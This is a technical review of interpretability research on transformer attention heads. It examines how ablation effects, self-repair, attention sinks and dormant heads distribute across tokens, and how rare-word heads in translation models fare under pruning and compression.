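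Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication. They had to restrict the calculation to the top 2% of tokens and limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because tokens with a direct effect near zero otherwise gave enormous percentages that dominated the average. With these limits, the figure could also mean that LayerNorm more than makes up for the head on about 30% of these tokens and does little on the rest.

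Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, also contribute. Some of their neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote, so they have less to cancel when that head is removed. Different neurons do this on different text. For one head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens.

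Rushing and Nanda plotted direct effect against change in logit on 5,000 tokens for four hand-picked heads of Pythia-410M. Two of the heads look partly self-repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranges from far less than the direct effect to far more. When the repair exceeds the direct effect, the model does better without the head. The other two heads show no clear relationship between direct effect and change in logit. One of them, L20H14, has substantial direct effects, so later parts of the model may be compensating for nearly all of them.

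Self-repair therefore changes the shape of the distribution of a head's per-token ablation effects, as well as its average. A head might make a large contribution on 2% of tokens, but if later layers compensate on most of those tokens, its ablation effects could look much more even across tokens. The tokens with the largest direct effects can then differ from those with the largest ablation effects.

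### Differences between kinds of token

The ablation from the previous section that raised the loss by 0.0117 nats on average gives a coarser view, since it compares kinds of token rather than individual tokens. Adler, Byers and Crovella report it in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. The ablation involves five heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 Small that write the current position in the text into the residual stream. Three of them do this indirectly, by attending mostly to the start-of-text marker and smoothly changing how much they attend to it with position.

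The researchers found the 20 dimensions into which the five heads write position and deleted only that part of the heads' outputs. The measured effect therefore belongs to a subspace that the heads share, and it can't be divided among them. Deleting the same 20 dimensions from the other heads in layer 1 raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, so the effect does seem to come from the position signal. Deleting them from the five heads changed attention patterns most in layer 2, which suggests that heads there use the signal.

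The loss rose most on tokens inside numbers, where the rise was 2.4 times the average, and fell slightly on tokens that continue a word. Adler and colleagues conclude that the position signal helps the model continue sequences, such as numbered lists, but doesn't help it assemble words from pieces. However, the kind of token with the largest average effect may account for little of the total effect if it is rare. If 3% of tokens were inside numbers, they would account for only 7% of the overall rise in loss.

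The study found a similar problem with its own score for heads, which measures how far a head's output departs from what average attention patterns predict. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. On ordinary text, the score is too low for these heads because such text seldom triggers them.

### A per-token measure that disagrees with ablation

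Ablation isn't the only way to score a head on individual tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, make many small random changes to one head's weights and record the overall loss and the loss on a particular token each time. The per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi_t = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L - L^*,\; \ell_t - L\big),$$

where $L$ is the overall loss after a change, $L^*$ is the loss of the original model, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. After subtracting each head's average, a negative value means that changes which damage the model overall also tend to damage its prediction of this token, so the head is probably helping to predict it. A positive value means that the head is working against the token.

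For two heads of a 3-million-parameter model, Baker and colleagues found negligible correlation between the per-token susceptibilities and the per-token effect of removing the head, on both computer code and mathematics problems. In a legal text, repeated phrases stood out clearly in the susceptibilities of a third head, while the changes in loss from zeroing that head showed no such pattern.

When effects are rare, a low correlation between the effect of removing a head and its susceptibility is weaker evidence that the two measures disagree. Suppose removing a head matters on only 0.5% of tokens, by the same amount each time, and its susceptibility on those tokens is one standard deviation from the average. The correlation over all tokens would still be only about 0.07 in magnitude. The measures also involve different changes to the model, since zeroing a head is a large change to its output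 and susceptibility concerns small changes to its weights. And a single pattern shared by all heads, related to where words begin and end, accounts for most of the variance in susceptibility, 95% in the first layer and 99% in the second.

Still, positive and negative susceptibilities cancel, as ablation effects do. On 163,000 tokens of code, one head's positive values added up to 171,561 and its negative values to −145,342, so the net total was 8% of the sum of their absolute values. For another head, that share was 19%.

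Sorting tokens by their spelling isn't always enough. In text from scientific papers, one head's susceptibilities for the token "to" form two clusters, positive for the ordinary English word and negative for the typesetting command that prints an arrow. An average over every "to" would fall between the clusters and describe neither use.

### Little is known about most heads

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits a tail to per-token effects, or reports the share held by the most affected tokens, for a large number of heads. The closest results measure other kinds of spread. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested every head in Llama 3 8B Instruct (more than 1,000) on prompts that tell the model not to mention a word. Most heads had essentially no effect on whether the model produced the word, while a few changed its logit by up to 4 in either direction. This is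 a spread over heads on one narrow task, like the extreme head of Gemma-7B in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, and a head that has no effect on this task might matter a great deal on others.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* plots loss by position, but it removes between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at once and averages over tokens at similar positions. Its plots therefore don't show the effect of a single head or the effect on a single token either.

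The best figure for how unevenly a head's effect is spread over tokens therefore comes from one head of one small model, and McDougall and colleagues chose that head because it was unusual. Rushing and Nanda observed that direct effects are sparse across many more heads, but they didn't report what share of each head's effect falls on its top tokens. Existing methods could fill this gap. In their Pythia-1B experiment, Rushing and Nanda already ablated every head and measured the change in the correct token's logit on a million tokens. Recording the change in loss as well, and sorting the tokens by it for each head, would give the share that falls on the top 1% or 5% of tokens.

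## Why a head acts on some tokens and not on others

L10H7 in GPT-2 Small acts mainly where the model is about to repeat a content word. Other heads have other triggers, and a head usually adds little to the residual stream when its trigger is absent. Even when a head acts, its output may be irrelevant to the next word, or the model may already give that word such a high probability that the head's contribution barely changes the loss.

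### Where attention goes when nothing matches

A head's attention weights for a token always add up to one, so the head must always attend to something. If no key in the text matches the query well, most of the weight usually goes to the first token, which is often a special start-of-text marker. Researchers call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that in 98% of the heads of Llama and similar models, the first token frequently gets more attention than any other token.

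Attending to the sink does little because its value vector tends to be very small. If it is close to zero, the head's output on token $i$ is approximately

$$a_i \approx (1 - \alpha_{i1})\,\tilde a_i ,$$

where $\alpha_{i1}$ is the weight on the first token and $\tilde a_i$ is what the head would write if it divided all of its attention among the other tokens in the same proportions. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this and treats $1 - \alpha_{i1}$ as a gate on the head's output.

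The gate can open abruptly because softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first token's key scores 8 against the current query while all the others score 0. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the first token gets 2,981/(2,981 + 99), or 97% of the attention, and the gate is only 3% open. If one of the other tokens matches the query and scores 12, that token gets 98% of the attention and the first token gets 2%.

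*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that acts on only some tokens. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start-of-text marker. The paper compares this behavior to an if-else statement. In the paper's example, the marker has the smallest value vector of any token and the apostrophe has the largest.

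A trigger can also be a whole kind of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B, L16H25, that attends to a range of tokens in GitHub code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text. Zeroing the head raised the loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. Its average importance score therefore depends mostly on how much code the evaluation set contains.

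### Why models learn to rest a head on one token

Guo and colleagues studied how attention sinks form by training a one-layer model on an artificial task. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. After any other character, the next one depended only on the current character, so the feed-forward layer could predict it alone. The model's single attention head learned to copy after the triggers and attended to the first token everywhere else.

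In their account, two changes during training reinforce each other. Once the first token has a small value vector, attending to it is harmless, so training makes tokens that don't need the head attend to it more. Once many tokens attend to it, its value vector gets added to all of their outputs, so training shrinks that vector further. They expect a head to go dormant if the model can predict the next token well without it and adding information from ordinary tokens would make the prediction worse.

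Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need a sink for one task of this type. The model has to output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger and zero everywhere else. In a one-layer model, as the worst-case error goes to zero, the attention on the first token must approach 100% at every position without a trigger. Roughly, a head that kept a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens could output zero only if their value vectors were close to zero, but then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that the task needs no sink if the attention weights don't have to add up to one.

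*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found similar evidence in a much larger model, with 15 billion parameters. It gave heads an explicit off switch, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token and multiplies the head's output. Average attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 7.3% with one factor per head, and to 4.8% with a separate factor for each number in the head's output. The factors averaged only 0.17 and 0.12, respectively, so the heads were mostly off. Restricting the factors to between 0.5 and 1, so that they could no longer switch a head off, brought attention on the first token back up to 45.1%. This is good evidence that sinks are mainly a way to switch heads off.

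Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many heads off helps a model by limiting how much its attention layers mix information between tokens. In a deep model, too much mixing makes the tokens' representations hard to tell apart. When they changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' representations if they had removed the start-of-text marker. They also report that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, though such a head may still act on a small share of tokens.

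### How many heads are inactive on a given input

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many heads they could switch off on a given input. They compared twelve ways to decide whether a head is inactive. Six use a head's raw values, and the other six divide the same quantity by its average over the heads in that layer.

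| Quantity measured | The head counts as inactive if this is |
|---|---|
| Average attention on the first token | high |
| Average entropy of the attention weights (how spread out they are) | low |
| Size of the first token's value vector | small |
| Average size of all value vectors | small |
| Size of the head's output on the last token | small |
| Average size of the head's output over all tokens | small |

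The researchers recalculated these quantities for every input, zeroed the heads that fell beyond a threshold, and recorded the model's answer. They tested 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Excluding first-token attention, the best criterion for each model let them zero an average of 12.2% of heads per question while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. This ranged from 5.8% to 20.6% across models. Using first-token attention, they could zero an average of only 4.6%. On two other tests, PIQA and WinoGrande, the best criteria let them zero 21.4% and 14.5%.

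The most reliable criterion was the average size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, which ranked first for 8 of the 14 models. Attention on the first token did worse, partly because some models use other tokens as sinks. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2-7B uses two sinks. First-token attention also varies with the type of input. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, its threshold had to be 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, while the threshold for relative output size changed only from 0.457 to 0.435.

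The zeroed heads can differ from one question to the next, so one couldn't necessarily delete 12% of a model's heads permanently. The 12% figure is also slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best criterion and threshold for each model on the same questions they used to measure accuracy.

The best criterion is also an average over tokens, so it has the same weakness as the mean score. MMLU prompts with five worked examples are about 3,000 tokens long. Suppose a head's output has size 1 on 30 of these tokens and 0.02 on the rest. Its average size is 0.03, so it would count as inactive if a typical head in its layer averaged 1, even though it was fully active on 30 tokens. Zeroing it might not change the answer, since the test only measures the prediction at the end of the prompt. The experiment shows that many heads are unnecessary for a given answer, but they may still matter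 for other tokens in the prompt.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also followed three texts as they grew to 512 tokens. Measured by first-token attention, the share of inactive heads fell as the texts got longer, which makes sense because attention is split among more tokens. In the example with scores of 8 and 0, the sink's share of attention would drop from 97% to 23% in a text of 10,000 tokens. Measured by relative output size, the share of inactive heads fluctuated at first and then settled.

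### What a triggered head writes

Successor heads are a well-studied example of what a head outputs after a match. They raise the logit of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "3" after "2".

In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues (2023) studied what such a head does in ordinary text. They sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens each from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found the tokens where the head reduced the loss. They grouped these tokens by how the correct next token related to the tokens the head attended to, and added up the reduction in loss for each group.

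| Category | The correct next token | Share of the reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | comes directly after an attended token in an ordered sequence | 38.2% |
| Copying | is the same as the most attended token | 11.7% |
| Acronym | is an acronym whose last letter stands for the most attended word | 10.8% |
| Greater-than | comes later in the sequence than an attended token, but not directly after it | 10.5% |
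| Other | fits none of these | 28.7% |

So even for a head named after succession, well over half of the benefit comes from something else. Acronyms have no obvious connection to counting, and a researcher who tested the head only on days and numbers would have missed its effect on them. The shares are of the reduction in loss, not of the number of tokens. They cover only tokens where the head helps, so they leave out any harm it does elsewhere.

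Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replicated the basic finding in an 18-layer model. The researchers took the model's representations of numbers, letters, days and months, and used each head's weights to calculate which of these items it would promote most in response to each one. The top head promoted the correct successor for about 80% of them. It wasn't very precise, since for "1" it also promoted "two", "second" and "February". The researchers then mean-ablated each head on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and averaged the effect on the correct successor's logit. The three heads that looked most like successor heads from their weights ranked first, third and fifth by this measure. An average works well here because almost every token in the test text is a trigger. The update left open whether the same heads also help with numbered lists, years or ordinary prose.

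Successor heads usually attend to the current token, so they act when that token belongs to an ordered sequence. But that attention pattern doesn't hold in every model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched for successor heads by their attention in three models with about a billion active parameters. All three models continued short sequences correctly at least 76% of the time. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the top candidates put at least 78% of their attention on the current token. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91% on the previous token and only 7% on the current one. Either Pythia continues sequences in a different way or the search picked the wrong head. Either way, attention patterns alone are a poor guide to what a head does.

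### One head with several triggers

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for viewing a head's behavior across a large body of text, and use it on heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One was an early-layer head that earlier work had studied for its part in measuring the width of a line of text. It turned out to have three triggers:

- At a newline, it attends to a previous newline, which helps the model work out how long the line is.
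- At the second part of a year, it attends to the first part. The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- At a later piece of a long word, it attends to an earlier piece, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

To check that these were different behaviors, the researchers took the pairs of tokens where the head's output was largest and plotted the queries, keys and outputs in the few dimensions where they varied most. The behaviors formed separate clusters in all three plots, and together these behaviors covered most of the examples the researchers looked at. The researchers didn't measure how much each behavior reduces the loss, so it's unclear which one the model relies on most.

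A trigger that looks simple can have unexpected limits. Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the model splits every year up to 1999 the same way. None of the examples they had looked at suggested this limit.

Some triggers aren't visible in the words. Another head in the same model tends to attend between a place and something that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country when one was foreign, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, though, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity, so grouping tokens by their spelling would not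 separate this "a" from any other. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

### The same push matters less when the model is already sure

Suppose a head is active and pushes up the right word. How much the loss changes when we remove the head still depends on how confident the model was. Let $p$ be the intact model's probability for the correct token, and suppose that ablation lowers this token's logit by $s$ and leaves the other logits alone. Here $s$ is what remains after any self-repair by later layers. Softmax then gives the correct token a new probability of

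$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-s}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-s}},$$

and the loss rises by $\ln p - \ln p'$, which simplifies to

$$d = s + \ln\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{-s}\right).$$

The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for three sizes of push.

| Probability with the head intact | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.43 | 4.31 |
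| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 4.99 |

If a head adds 2 to the correct token's logit, removing that contribution raises the loss by 1.43 nats when the model gave the token a probability of 0.5. When the model gave it 0.99, the loss rises by only 0.06 nats, because the probability falls only to 0.93. For a small contribution $s$, the loss rises by about $s(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct token. The training gradient shrinks by the same factor of $1-p$, so training does little to make a head help on tokens the model already predicts well. This fits the finding by Guo and colleagues that heads go dormant on such tokens.

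A head can have a very uneven effect on the loss even if it adds the same amount to the correct token's logit every time. Suppose it adds 2 to that logit on 100 tokens, and the model, with the head in place, gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 on 90 of them and 0.5 on the other 10. Removing the head raises the total loss by about 5.6 nats on the 90 tokens and 14.3 nats on the 10, so a tenth of the tokens account for 72% of the increase.

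The formula also shows how two useful heads can both look unimportant. If each adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.99, removing either one raises the loss by 0.06 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.43, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. This may partly explain why Baan and colleagues found heads whose removal made a significant difference only after they had pruned others.

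If a word other than the promoted one comes next, removing the head lowers the loss by $-\ln(1 - p + p\,e^{-s})$, where $p$ is now the probability of the promoted word. With $p = 0.01$ and $s = 2$, removing the head raises the loss by 1.99 nats if the promoted word comes next and lowers it by only 0.009 nats if it doesn't. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the promoted word comes next 1% of the time, so the average increase in loss is $0.01 \times 1.99 - 0.99 \times 0.009$, or about 0.01 nats. For the same push, the average increase is 0.04 nats at $p = 0.99$ and 0.43 at $p = 0.5$. The average effect is therefore largest when the promoted word is neither very likely nor very unlikely. A head that promotes words with $p = 0.01$ has a large effect on about one token in a hundred and almost none on the rest, even if it pushes by the same 2 logits on all of them.

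## Heads that attend to rare words in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and found a first-layer head that tends to attend to the least common word in the sentence. Their averaged importance score ranked this head first in its layer, and it probably acts in most sentences. It is therefore unlike head A, whose large effect on a few tokens nearly vanishes in the average, even though rare words seem like an obvious trigger for a head of that kind.

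### Two scores for 48 heads

Voita and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs per language from WMT, an annual translation competition. They also trained an English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. Each model's encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. Encoder heads can attend to words after the current one as well as before it, unlike the heads of GPT-2 or Llama.

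They scored every encoder head in two ways. The first score, which they call confidence, is the head's largest attention weight on any token except the end-of-sentence marker, averaged over the tokens of a development set (text kept out of training).

The second score uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing up a model's output among the parts that produced it. It starts from the logit of the model's top prediction and works backwards. If a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of inputs $u$, each input gets a share of $v$ in proportion to what it contributed. The relevance of $u$ for the output $o$ is then the sum, over all the neurons $z$ that $u$ feeds into, of its share of $z$ times the relevance of $z$:

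$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}, \qquad r_{u \leftarrow o} = \sum_{z} w_{u \to z}\; r_{z \leftarrow o}$$

For example, suppose a logit of 4 is the sum of 3 from neuron X and 1 from neuron Y, so X has a relevance of 0.75 and Y has 0.25. Two heads feed both neurons. The first head contributes a third of X's value and the second contributes two thirds. The first head contributes 2 to Y and the second contributes −1, so their shares of Y's total of 1 are 2 and −1. The first head's relevance is therefore 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75, and the second's is 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The relevances add up to 1 at every layer.

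Voita and colleagues added up the relevance of all the neurons in a head's output, normalized the result over the heads in the layer, and averaged it over every word the model generated for the development set. Like the mean score, this is an average over tokens, but it measures contributions to the logit of the word the model ranks first, whether or not that word is correct. Because it divides up the logit computed with every head in place, it doesn't show how far later layers would compensate for removing a head. The shares are approximate because the calculation ignores the model's nonlinear activation functions.

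### The head that points to the rarest word

In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest, and many of these had a recognizable function. Positional heads give their largest weight to the word just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads link words in a particular grammatical relation. One head in the English–Russian WMT model attends from a verb to its direct object 78% of the time, compared with 41% accuracy for a baseline that always guesses the most common relative position.

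In the first layer of all four models, the head that attends to rare words had much higher relevance than the other seven. In the subtitle model, it pointed to the rarest token in the sentence in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than 50% of cases. These figures cover only sentences whose rarest token is outside the 500 most common ones.

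The WMT figure is lower but more impressive, because WMT sentences are longer. They average 24 tokens, compared with 8 for subtitles, so a head that chose tokens at random would pick one of the two rarest about 8% of the time in WMT and 25% of the time in subtitles. The comparison is rough, since the sentences that meet the condition are probably longer than average.

In the subtitle model, confidence and relevance mostly agreed on which heads stood out. The only clear exception was this head, the first-layer head with the highest relevance, which had low confidence, meaning a low average maximum weight. It may simply spread its attention. In an eight-word sentence, a head that puts a weight of 0.3 on the rarest word and 0.1 on each of the others always gives the rarest word the most weight but has a confidence of only 0.3. The head could also put much of its weight on the end-of-sentence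 marker, which the confidence score leaves out.

The exception matters because low confidence can look like a reason to remove a head. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, Behnke and Heafield remove up to three-quarters of a translation model's heads early in training. They introduce the topic by noting that most heads are not confident and can be pruned after training. This may be true of most heads, but in these models, pruning the least confident heads first would risk removing the most relevant head in the first layer.

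### What the high average implies

The high average relevance is also evidence that the head matters on many of the words the model generates. If eight heads shared a layer's relevance equally, each would have 0.125. A head with a share of 0.1 at 99% of steps and all of its layer's relevance at the other 1% would average 0.109, which is still below an equal share. A head whose average is far above those of the other seven must have a large share at a considerable fraction of steps, unless negative shares elsewhere in the layer produced a few extreme values.

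This makes sense because nearly every sentence has a relatively rare word for the head to attend to, even if that particular word appears only once in a million words. The exceptions would be sentences made up entirely of very common words, such as many short subtitles.

The head may mainly affect the translation of other words in the sentence. Those words can attend to the rare word through this head and take up information about it, and rare words often indicate what a sentence is about. In "She sat on the bank and watched the kayaks", the rarest word is probably "kayaks", which suggests that the bank is a riverbank. Russian has different words for a riverbank and a bank that holds money, so the head might help mainly with translating "bank", a much more common word.

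One could test this by removing the head and comparing how much the loss rises on the rare word's translation with how much it rises on the rest of the sentence. The loss should rise mostly on the translations of rare words if the head mainly helps with those words, and on other words, especially ambiguous ones, if it mainly carries information about the topic. Voita and colleagues don't break down loss or BLEU by word frequency, so their results fit either explanation.

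### Pruning with learned gates

Relevance doesn't show whether a model could do without a head, so Voita and colleagues also pruned heads. They multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the same for every input, and trained the model to close as many gates as it could without translating much worse.

Ideally the training objective would include a penalty for each gate that isn't zero, but a count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives training no gradient to follow. They got around this by making the gates random. During training, each gate's value comes from a distribution that can produce exactly 0 or exactly 1 as well as anything in between. To build it, they took a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, stretched it slightly past both ends, and moved everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. The probability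 that a gate is open varies smoothly with the distribution's parameters, so the objective can penalize that instead:

$$L = L_{\text{xent}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. They started from a fully trained model and continued training it with this objective. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so they could delete the heads with closed gates.

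This method also evaluates heads by an average. Permanently closing a gate reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, so it lowers the total training objective if the average loss rises by less than $\lambda$ after the rest of the encoder has adapted. If nothing else could adapt, the method would treat heads A and B alike, since removing either raises the average loss by 0.01 nats. The main difference from the mean score is that other heads can learn to do what the removed head did.

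For English–Russian on WMT, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.15. On subtitles, they removed 44 of 48, which lowered it by 0.25. They also put gates on the decoder's 96 heads. On WMT, they cut the encoder from 48 heads to 14, the decoder's self-attention from 48 to 31, and its attention to the source sentence from 48 to 30. The pruned model scored 29.62 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model and 29.47 for a new model trained from scratch with the same arrangement of heads. The gap between the pruned and new models was wider when the three groups had only 5, 9 and 12 heads left, with scores of 28.90 and 28.41.

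A model trained on subtitles and pruned to 17 encoder heads still had heads for every previously identified function, including attention to rare words. But a function can survive without the head that originally performed it. The decoder was kept fixed during this experiment so that it couldn't take over work from the encoder, but functions still moved between encoder heads. For example, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

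Their summary that specialized heads are pruned last can also mislead readers about the rare-word head. They name only the positional and syntactic heads as the last to be pruned, and they don't discuss when the rare-word head disappears as the encoder shrinks below 17 heads.

### What 0.15 BLEU means for rare words

BLEU averages over a whole test set, so a loss of 0.15 could in principle come entirely from rare words. A short calculation gives an idea of how many. BLEU is the geometric mean of four precisions, the shares of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Write $p_n$ for the share of matching sequences of length $n$. A correct word belongs on average to $n\,p_n/p_1$ matching sequences of length $n$. If a fraction $f$ of all words go from right to wrong, $p_n$ therefore falls by a fraction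 of about $nf/p_1$. Averaging over the four lengths gives

$$\frac{\text{fall in BLEU}}{\text{BLEU}} \approx \frac{2.5\,f}{p_1}.$$

Suppose the model scores 29.6 BLEU and 60% of its words match the reference. A drop of 0.15 BLEU then corresponds to about one more wrong word in every 820, or one every 34 sentences of 24 tokens. If rare words make up 1% of the text and the full model gets half of them right, the pruned model could get about a quarter of those correct words wrong.

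The BLEU score fell by only 0.15, which suggests that the pruned model kept some of its correct rare words. Losing all of them would have lowered the score by about 0.6, unless the model improved elsewhere. But errors spread evenly over common words could also cause a drop of 0.15, so the score can't show whether pruning hurt rare words in particular. To find out, one would have to sort the words by frequency and count the correct ones in each group before and after pruning.

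### A similar head in a multilingual model

Four years later, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, looked for the same kinds of heads in a single model that translates between English and German, French and Romanian in both directions. They, too, found one rare-word head in the first encoder layer. Its largest weight fell on one of the two rarest words in the following shares of cases:

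| Other language | Translating into English | Translating from English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 31% | 33% |
| French | 36% | 36% |
| Romanian | 19% | 26% |

These figures are lower than the 50% or more that Voita and colleagues found on WMT, but Voita's team doesn't mention excluding sentences made up of common words, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. No decoder head reached 10%, the rate a random choice would achieve in a 20-word sentence. So this kind of head seems to be a regular feature of translation encoders, though it was less accurate here.

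Zhang and colleagues also used learned gates, and they fine-tuned and pruned the model separately for each translation direction. Pruning removed roughly two thirds of its 144 heads and lowered BLEU by 0.28 on average. The rare-word head they describe was among those that remained. Some positional heads disappeared during pruning while new ones emerged, which they attribute to positional attention being easy to learn. They didn't measure how much the rare-word head contributes to translation, and no later study seems to have done so.

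### Compressed models and infrequent text

Other researchers have tested whether compressing a translation model hurts rare text more than common text. They removed or simplified individual weights throughout the model, so the results aren't specific to attention heads.

Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, trained models to translate from English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, gradually setting the smallest weights to zero during training. The text came from religious magazines. They tested each model on the most frequent sentences in the corpus and on a random sample. For German, they also sorted the sentences by the average log-frequency of their tokens in the training data. The table compares the full model's BLEU with that of a model with 90% of its weights removed.

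| Average token frequency | Training text | Frequent sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.0 → 24.9 | 31.4 → 29.5 | 22.4 → 23.1 |
| Middle | 80.1 → 26.8 | 35.4 → 34.7 | 24.0 → 23.6 |
| High | 78.9 → 28.6 | 48.6 → 48.1 | 25.5 → 24.9 |

Ahia and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves performance on frequent sentences and disproportionately harms performance on infrequent ones. The table only partly supports this. Among the frequent sentences, BLEU fell by 2.0 for those with the rarest words and by 0.5 for those with the most common words. But in the random sample, BLEU rose slightly for the sentences with the rarest words and fell for the others.

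They also call the drop from 62.0 to 24.9 on training text striking, and take it to confirm that the extra weights help the full model memorize unusual sentences. The full model clearly memorized a lot, but the drop for sentences with rare words was the smallest of the three, both in BLEU points and as a percentage. The training figures therefore don't show that pruning removed more memorized material from unusual sentences than from ordinary ones.

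This breakdown is also by sentence, so it could miss an effect on single words. If one token in a 20-token sentence is a thousand times rarer than the others, the average log-frequency falls by only 0.35, the same as if every token were about 30% rarer. A sentence with one very rare name could easily land in the middle group. Sentences in the low group are also more than twice as long as those in the high group, so length may explain some of the difference. Human raters scored the pruned model's German translations about 0.1 lower on a six-point scale on both test sets, with no sign of a much larger loss on the random sentences.

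In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) compared languages instead of words. They compressed M2M-100, a 12-billion-parameter model that covers 100 languages, and tested it on 3,763 pairs of source and target languages. Setting 30% of the weights to zero lowered average BLEU from 22.44 to 20.95, or 6.6%, but some language pairs lost far more. The relative drop tended to be larger for pairs with less training data.

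They also compared translations sentence by sentence, using a measure of overlap in short character sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Out of a few million translations, 1,521 scored more than 0.5 lower after the 30% pruning, and 863 scored more than 0.5 higher. In one of the worse translations, a sentence about traffic flow became a statement about the earliest inhabitants of a place. A second version, which stored the model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 32, lost only 0.6% of its average BLEU, but 268 of its translations got much worse and 308 got much better.

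Their closest test to word frequency covers rare meanings, such as "shot" in the sense of a drink. One score measures how often the model wrongly chooses a more common meaning. It rose from 52.8 to 53.7 in the 8-bit model and to only 52.9 in the model with 30% of its weights removed. If compression makes models choose common meanings more often, the effect on this test was small.

### Rare tokens in language models

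Heads that attend to rare tokens also exist outside translation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, that it uses to recite its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of paragraphs from the Pile, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442 paragraphs. Sometimes the recitation depended on a single distinctive word. In one newsletter form, replacing "email" with a random token made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier, although "email" was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt.

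The researchers then computed how sensitive the loss on these paragraphs is to each weight, with a second term that keeps the model's behavior on other paragraphs unchanged. They scored each component by the largest gradient of any of its weights. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 scored highest. This head tends to attend to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", and Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize a paragraph by its collection of rare words.

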